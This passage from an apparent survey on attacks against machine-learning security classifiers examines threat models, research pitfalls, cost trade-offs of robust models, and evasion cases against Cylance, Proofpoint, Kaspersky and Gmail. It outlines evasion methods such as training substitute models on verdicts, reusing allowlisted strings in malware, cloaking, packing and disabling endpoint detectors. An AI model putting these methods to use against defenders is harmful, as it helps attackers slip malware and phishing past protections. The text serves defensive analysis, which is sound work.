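Suppose a company runs a public website where anyone can upload a file and learn whether the classifier flags it as malicious. Its defenders see every query, so they can keep a history and limit how fast each user sends files. But people use the site because they have suspicious files, and many of those files are variants of one another. So a flagged upload is no evidence that someone is probing the classifier, and an upload that resembles earlier ones is only weak evidence.

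The history also has to be much longer than in the experiment. If the site receives a million files a day, a shared history of 50 entries covers about four seconds, and an attacker can wait longer than that between queries. Storing a full day's history is practical, since by Chen and colleagues' figures a million entries of 256 numbers each take up about half a gigabyte. An attacker could still send one query a day, but the company would probably retrain its model several times before the search finished.

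A fair test of this scanner would assume that the attacker knows its design, including the type of history it keeps, because many people could reveal the design and rejections give some of it away. The test would keep the defence running and report how many queries, accounts and days each success took. It should also include an attacker who uploads only varied, ordinary files, trains a substitute model on the verdicts, and searches for a successful change on their own computer. A similarity detector would have little to flag, because the uploaded files need not resemble one another. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this route but do not test a defence against it.

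Now suppose the company sells the same detector as software that works without an internet connection. An attacker can buy a copy, or take one from a customer, and install it on an isolated computer. The attacker can then run as many queries as they like without the company seeing them. If the software keeps a history, the attacker can erase it or restore the computer to an earlier state after each attempt. The attacker can also extract a secret key stored in the software. For this product, unlimited queries and full knowledge are realistic assumptions, and a defence that fails under them gives customers little protection against a determined attacker.

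The company could give each customer a slightly different model, so that the attacker's copy is only a substitute for the victim's. However, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks made against many substitutes at once transferred well. The company could also keep part of the detector on its own servers, but it would then lose customers who need to work offline.

An attacker who tests files on their own copy of the detector sends the victim only the finished one, so the victim's query history contains no earlier attempts to compare it with. The file still has to get past the victim's mail filter, sandbox and analysts, and the attacker may have no copy of those to test against. An organisation that buys the detector can estimate its protection by taking files that already evade the detector and counting how many the other layers stop.

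## Research threat models and attacks on deployed systems

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, and they chose the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and has the resources to do. If real attackers behave differently, defenders may spend money defending against attacks that nobody uses and neglect cruder ones that work. Critics have complained about this mismatch since at least 2010, and evidence from deployed systems supports much of what they say. But it is much less certain that the risk is small just because sophisticated attacks are rarely seen.

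### Good results in the laboratory

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson asked why so few organisations used the network anomaly detectors that researchers published. They argued that machine learning works best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike anything it has seen. Harmless traffic also varies enormously, which leads to false alarms. Even when an event is unusual, an analyst has to work out whether it is an attack. These problems arise even if no attacker knows anything about the model.

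In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes:

- **Data:** the examples don't represent real conditions, or some of their labels are wrong.
- **Training:** the model learns from information it would not have in practice, it learns an accidental pattern, or the researchers tune its settings on the test data.
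- **Evaluation:** the researchers don't compare the model with simpler methods, choose a measure that hides its weaknesses, or ignore the base rate.
- **Use:** the researchers test the system only in a laboratory, or assume an unsuitable threat model.

Every paper made at least three of these mistakes. Accidental patterns were present in 20 per cent of the papers. As an example, Arp and colleagues describe a data set in which many of the attacks come from one part of the internet, so the model learns to recognise a range of addresses. If 90 per cent of the attacks came from there, the model could detect 90 per cent of them in a test without learning anything about how attacks work. An attacker could get past it by using a server somewhere else.

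Mixing old and new files is another common problem. If researchers train a malware detector on files from December and test it on files from the previous June, the detector has already learned from malware six months newer than the test files, so the test overestimates how well it detects new malware. An attacker doesn't need any special technique to benefit from these mistakes, because the detector was never as good as its published results suggested.

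### Attackers don't have to keep their changes small

Many papers on evasion limit how much the attacker can change an input (d_max in the earlier formula). According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), Gilmer and others examined the usual justifications for such limits in 2018 and found no realistic scenario in which the changes had to be too small to notice, and many in which the attacker had simpler options. A malware author, for instance, can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works.

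Evtimov and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, attacked machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process an input they were not designed for.

Suppose a mail system uses one model to identify a message's language and a separate spam model for each language. If the first model returns "unknown", the code records a spam score of zero. A spammer can then get through by mixing several languages in one message. As in the Gmail attack, improving the spam models wouldn't help, because they never run on the message.

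Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. The researchers therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. Preventing every attack is usually impossible, so the aim is to make an attack take much more effort than it is worth. But cutting off responses doesn't stop someone who can test attacks on their own copy of the detector.

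### What a phishing detector missed

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of how attackers evade learned models in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or the carefully altered inputs that researchers study. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites.

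Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial phishing detector that compares a screenshot of each website with the real websites of well-known brands and scores the similarity. The detector treats sites with high scores as phishing and sites with low scores as benign. If the score is in between, it lets users see the page but queues it for a person to check. The company accepts that users will see some phishing pages this way, because blocking every doubtful page would also block many legitimate ones.

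In the data that Apruzzese and colleagues obtained, about 9,000 samples fell into this uncertain range in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may have missed them even though nobody was trying to fool it. The researchers looked more closely at a small part of the rest. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, the attackers had used simple techniques such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. For example, a blurred logo can confuse a model that compares images, but the victim still recognises it.

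This is good evidence that simple methods work against a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody used more advanced ones. The sample contained only pages with uncertain scores, so it would miss the most successful attacks, which push a page's score low enough for the detector to call it benign.

The number of pages the researchers examined closely also matters. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. If 1 per cent of the 9,000 samples had come from someone who used gradients, a random selection of 100 would still have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none of those 90 pages. Even if it contained one, the researchers might not be able to tell from a screenshot how the attacker had chosen the changes.

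A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues tested this by showing 126 participants real phishing pages that had got past the detector's stricter threshold, without mentioning phishing beforehand. Most participants recognised the poorly made pages, but some of the better ones fooled nearly everyone, including people who worked in IT. A company that wants to prevent fraud should therefore first fix the misses that look convincing to users, even if the cruder ones are more common. A detection rate that counts every page equally does not distinguish between the two.

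Real attackers also get phishing emails past several layers of defence. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the automatic layers before its recipient recognised it as phishing. Some attackers used cloaking, in which a website shows the phishing page to its intended victims and something harmless to security scanners. A classifier that examines the harmless page can label it correctly and still miss the attack. The study cannot show how many other messages got through, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and reported.

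### Time, accounts and expertise

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning. The early layers block most attacks by checking for signs of automation and other large-scale abuse. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which receives few events. Because the system combines evidence from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, a spammer may not know which action led to detection, or even that a learned model was involved.

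An attack that needs thousands of attempts would probably trigger the early layers long before the attacker learned anything about the last model. If Facebook blocked each account after 50 attempts, an attack that needs 5,000 attempts would take 100 accounts, and its cost would depend mainly on how hard accounts are to get. At an industry event in 2015, an engineering manager at Facebook said the company made developer accounts scarcer and asked for more verification because spammers give up on campaigns that lose money. He added that changing the product often worked better than adding a spam classifier.

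Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays almost nothing per query but wants results today might prefer the third-place team's method.

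Few research papers consider such costs. Of the 1,549 papers that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Seventy-eight of those dealt only with deep learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human work involved. Half the papers came with published code.

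The papers also use basic terms inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. Some "black-box" attackers know nothing about the model and have no data to build a substitute from, while others have a ready-made model for the same task. Only some papers give a "white-box" attacker the training data. A defence that stops 90 per cent of black-box attacks in one paper might therefore do much worse against the black-box attacker in another.

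Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers study whole systems, estimate the attacker's costs, including labour, and publish their code. They also ask companies to describe the structure of their defences and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OBELISK, the Gmail study and Anthropic's bounty programme each fit part of this advice, and they revealed weaknesses that testing a single model would have missed.

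### When a more robust model is worth the cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need models that are especially hard to fool. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues use a simple formula to compare the costs of the two kinds of model.

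Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of all inputs that come from an attacker trying to fool it. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its average cost per input is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The robust model's accuracy is lower by z. The formula assumes that attacks succeed against it only as often as it makes ordinary errors, so its average cost is

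(1 − A + z) × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is cheaper if

z < cₐpA / [cₐp + cₙ(1 − p)].

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z < pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05 per cent. But the answer changes considerably if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error:

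| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary error | Lowest accuracy at which the robust model is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The same | 94.05% |
| 10 times as much | 86.3% |
| 100 times as much | 47.3% |

It is unrealistic to assume that all errors are equally harmful for most security classifiers, as the earlier comparison with a silent detector showed. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude. In their example, an honest customer may repay a loan made by mistake, but a criminal may already have moved the money abroad.

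The last row of the table also shows where the formula stops being useful. A model with 47.3 per cent accuracy would misclassify more than half of its inputs. If those errors were mostly false alarms, no SOC could handle them, whatever average cost the formula gave. A company should therefore compare only models that stay within its alert budget.

The value of p is also hard to estimate. Raff and colleagues suggest carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If analysts check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, they can be about 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.1 per cent. But on a system that handles a million files a day, 0.1 per cent would still be 1,000 attacks a day. The analysts would also have to recognise any attacks in the sample, and p can rise quickly once an attacker finds a method that works.

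Raff and colleagues consider evasion a realistic threat even if the attacker knows little about the model. They cite a study in which such attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They judge white-box attacks impractical in most cases, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For malware, they point to packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that a static scanner can't read its contents. Criminals can get packing tools without knowing anything about machine learning. A sandbox or endpoint monitor may still detect the packed program when it runs.

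Raff and colleagues also call poisoning unrealistic for an average company. They suggest digitally signing each training example and its label so that the company notices if someone later changes either. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop an attacker who contributes a harmful example before anyone labels it, as in the backdoor attacks on malware classifiers. The VirusTotal experiment, in which altered malware led many products to flag a harmless program, is a reason to take poisoning more seriously for companies that rely on shared feeds.

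Their recommendation has exceptions. They advise governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products to consider robust models. They also see a stronger case for robust models when an attacker has stolen the model or can extract it from software on a customer's computer. Many security classifiers fit one of these cases, so advice for an average company may not suit an antivirus vendor.

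### Cylance, Proofpoint and Kaspersky

Cylance's antivirus software combined a learned model with a list meant to prevent false alarms about legitimate programs. In 2019, researchers examined a copy of the product and worked out which pieces of text the list used. When they added such text to malware, the product labelled it benign. Raff and colleagues note that researchers had described much the same attack on spam filters in 2005, when they added words from legitimate mail to spam.

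Cylance's list responded to text that an attacker could copy, unlike an allowlist of exact file fingerprints. Rate limits would not have helped, because anyone could get a copy of the product. Raff and colleagues therefore consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case, and Cylance's fix reportedly included such a model.

In the Proofpoint case, researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter and read its scores in the message headers. They trained a substitute model on these scores and used it to write messages that the real model accepted. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because the attack did not affect the other parts of the filter. They base this on Proofpoint's own response, so an independent test of the whole filter would be more convincing. Removing the scores from the headers would have made the substitute harder to build,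 but an attacker could still have learned something from which messages arrived.

Kaspersky researchers attacked the company's own malware detector. They assumed that the detector ran in the cloud and that customers' computers sent it only the features of a suspicious file, which avoids the legal problems and heavy traffic of uploading malware. The attacks they built with a substitute model worked on the real one. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the researchers considered only defences that changed the model, although the company could also have monitored who was sending so many queries.

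These cases differ from the Gmail attack in how much of the defence they tested:

| System | What helped the attacker | What the attack got past |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | A copy of the product | The learned detector in one antivirus product |
| Proofpoint | Scores in email headers | One model in a larger email filter |
| Kaspersky | Verdicts on many submitted files | The company's malware model, in its own test |
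| Gmail | The exact parameters of the file-type model | The whole mail defence, with one PDF |

Only the Gmail attack demonstrated end-to-end evasion, and it used a single file. The Cylance result is serious for anyone who relied mainly on that product, but a sandbox or a second scanner would have given an organisation another chance to catch the malware. Researchers made the discovery in all four cases, and a criminal who found the same weakness would have every reason not to publish it.

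Criminals defeated a learned model in a fraud against a Chinese tax office, but it was a face-recognition system, not a security classifier. Beginning in 2018, they used deepfake software to turn photographs of other people into moving faces, then used a modified phone to feed these images to the system in place of the camera's picture. They issued fake invoices under the false identities and obtained 77 million dollars. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers. The fraud also resembles the attacks on routers and parsers, since the criminals controlled what reached the model.

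### Switching off the detector

An intruder who already controls a computer may be able to stop its security software or block the software's connection to the cloud. Ransomware groups often try this before they encrypt files. If the attempt succeeds, the classifier makes no decision, so its accuracy and robustness do not matter. Intruders usually do this late in the kill chain, after earlier layers such as the mail filter have missed the attack.

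A defender can treat it as a warning sign when a detector stops reporting, but this also happens for harmless reasons, such as a flat battery or a bad connection. If 2 per cent of a company's 5,000 laptops unexpectedly stop reporting each day for such reasons, they produce 100 alerts a day, and an alert caused by an intruder switching off a detector is easy to miss among them. The company can narrow the search to laptops that are still sending traffic over its network after their detectors have stopped reporting. If there are only five of these a day, an analyst can check them all.

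This comparison works because the intruder doesn't control the network monitor. A second detector on the same laptop would help much less, since an intruder who controls the laptop might switch off both. The layers therefore need to be separate as well as different, for the same reason Littlewood and Strigini recommended running two intrusion detectors on different computers.

### What the missing gradient attacks mean

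Some researchers have gone further than Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes its main claim in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in network monitoring. No one has found a real intruder who used gradients. Outsiders don't have the model's parameters, get no response when they query the monitor, and can't change one feature of the traffic without affecting others.

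This is a reasonable argument about gradients, but it doesn't show that evasion is rare. According to the 2026 paper itself, the most practical attacks are simple changes that are very easy to produce and made without any knowledge of the model. A company that doesn't defend against gradient-based attacks still needs a defence against these. The phishing pages support the same conclusion, since blurring and misspelling were enough to evade detection.

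A model without a gradient can also be vulnerable to the small changes that gradients help to find. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This would probably take more attempts than using the gradient, but an attacker with a copy of the model can make them with very little effort.

The lack of known cases is partly due to how defenders find attacks. They investigate files that raise an alert or cause visible damage, and a file that evades every defence may do neither. Even if defenders find such a file later, 13 unusual bytes in a comment look much the same whether the attacker calculated them or found them by trial and error. Despite their paper's more definite title, Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could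 identify such attacks.

Attackers' costs can also change. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the main cost is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, rather than calculating an altered input. Suppose such a tool costs $50,000 to develop and saves $50 of manual work per campaign. The developer would break even after 1,000 campaigns, or after 100 if AI coding tools cut the development cost to $5,000. Selling the tool to other criminals could recover the money sooner.

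Improving other defences can have a similar effect by making simple attacks less successful. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on learned models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their conventional security. They therefore recommend including robustness in long-term plans even where it isn't urgent. Defenders can use past incidents to decide what to fix this year, but not to reliably predict what attackers will do after those fixes.

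The Gmail attack is a counterexample to the claim that white-box attacks are impractical against deployed systems. The attackers didn't need to break into anything because Google had published the model. The attack is not evidence that criminals do the same. The scrambling step that Google added as a defence takes so little time that even a small risk of attack could justify it.
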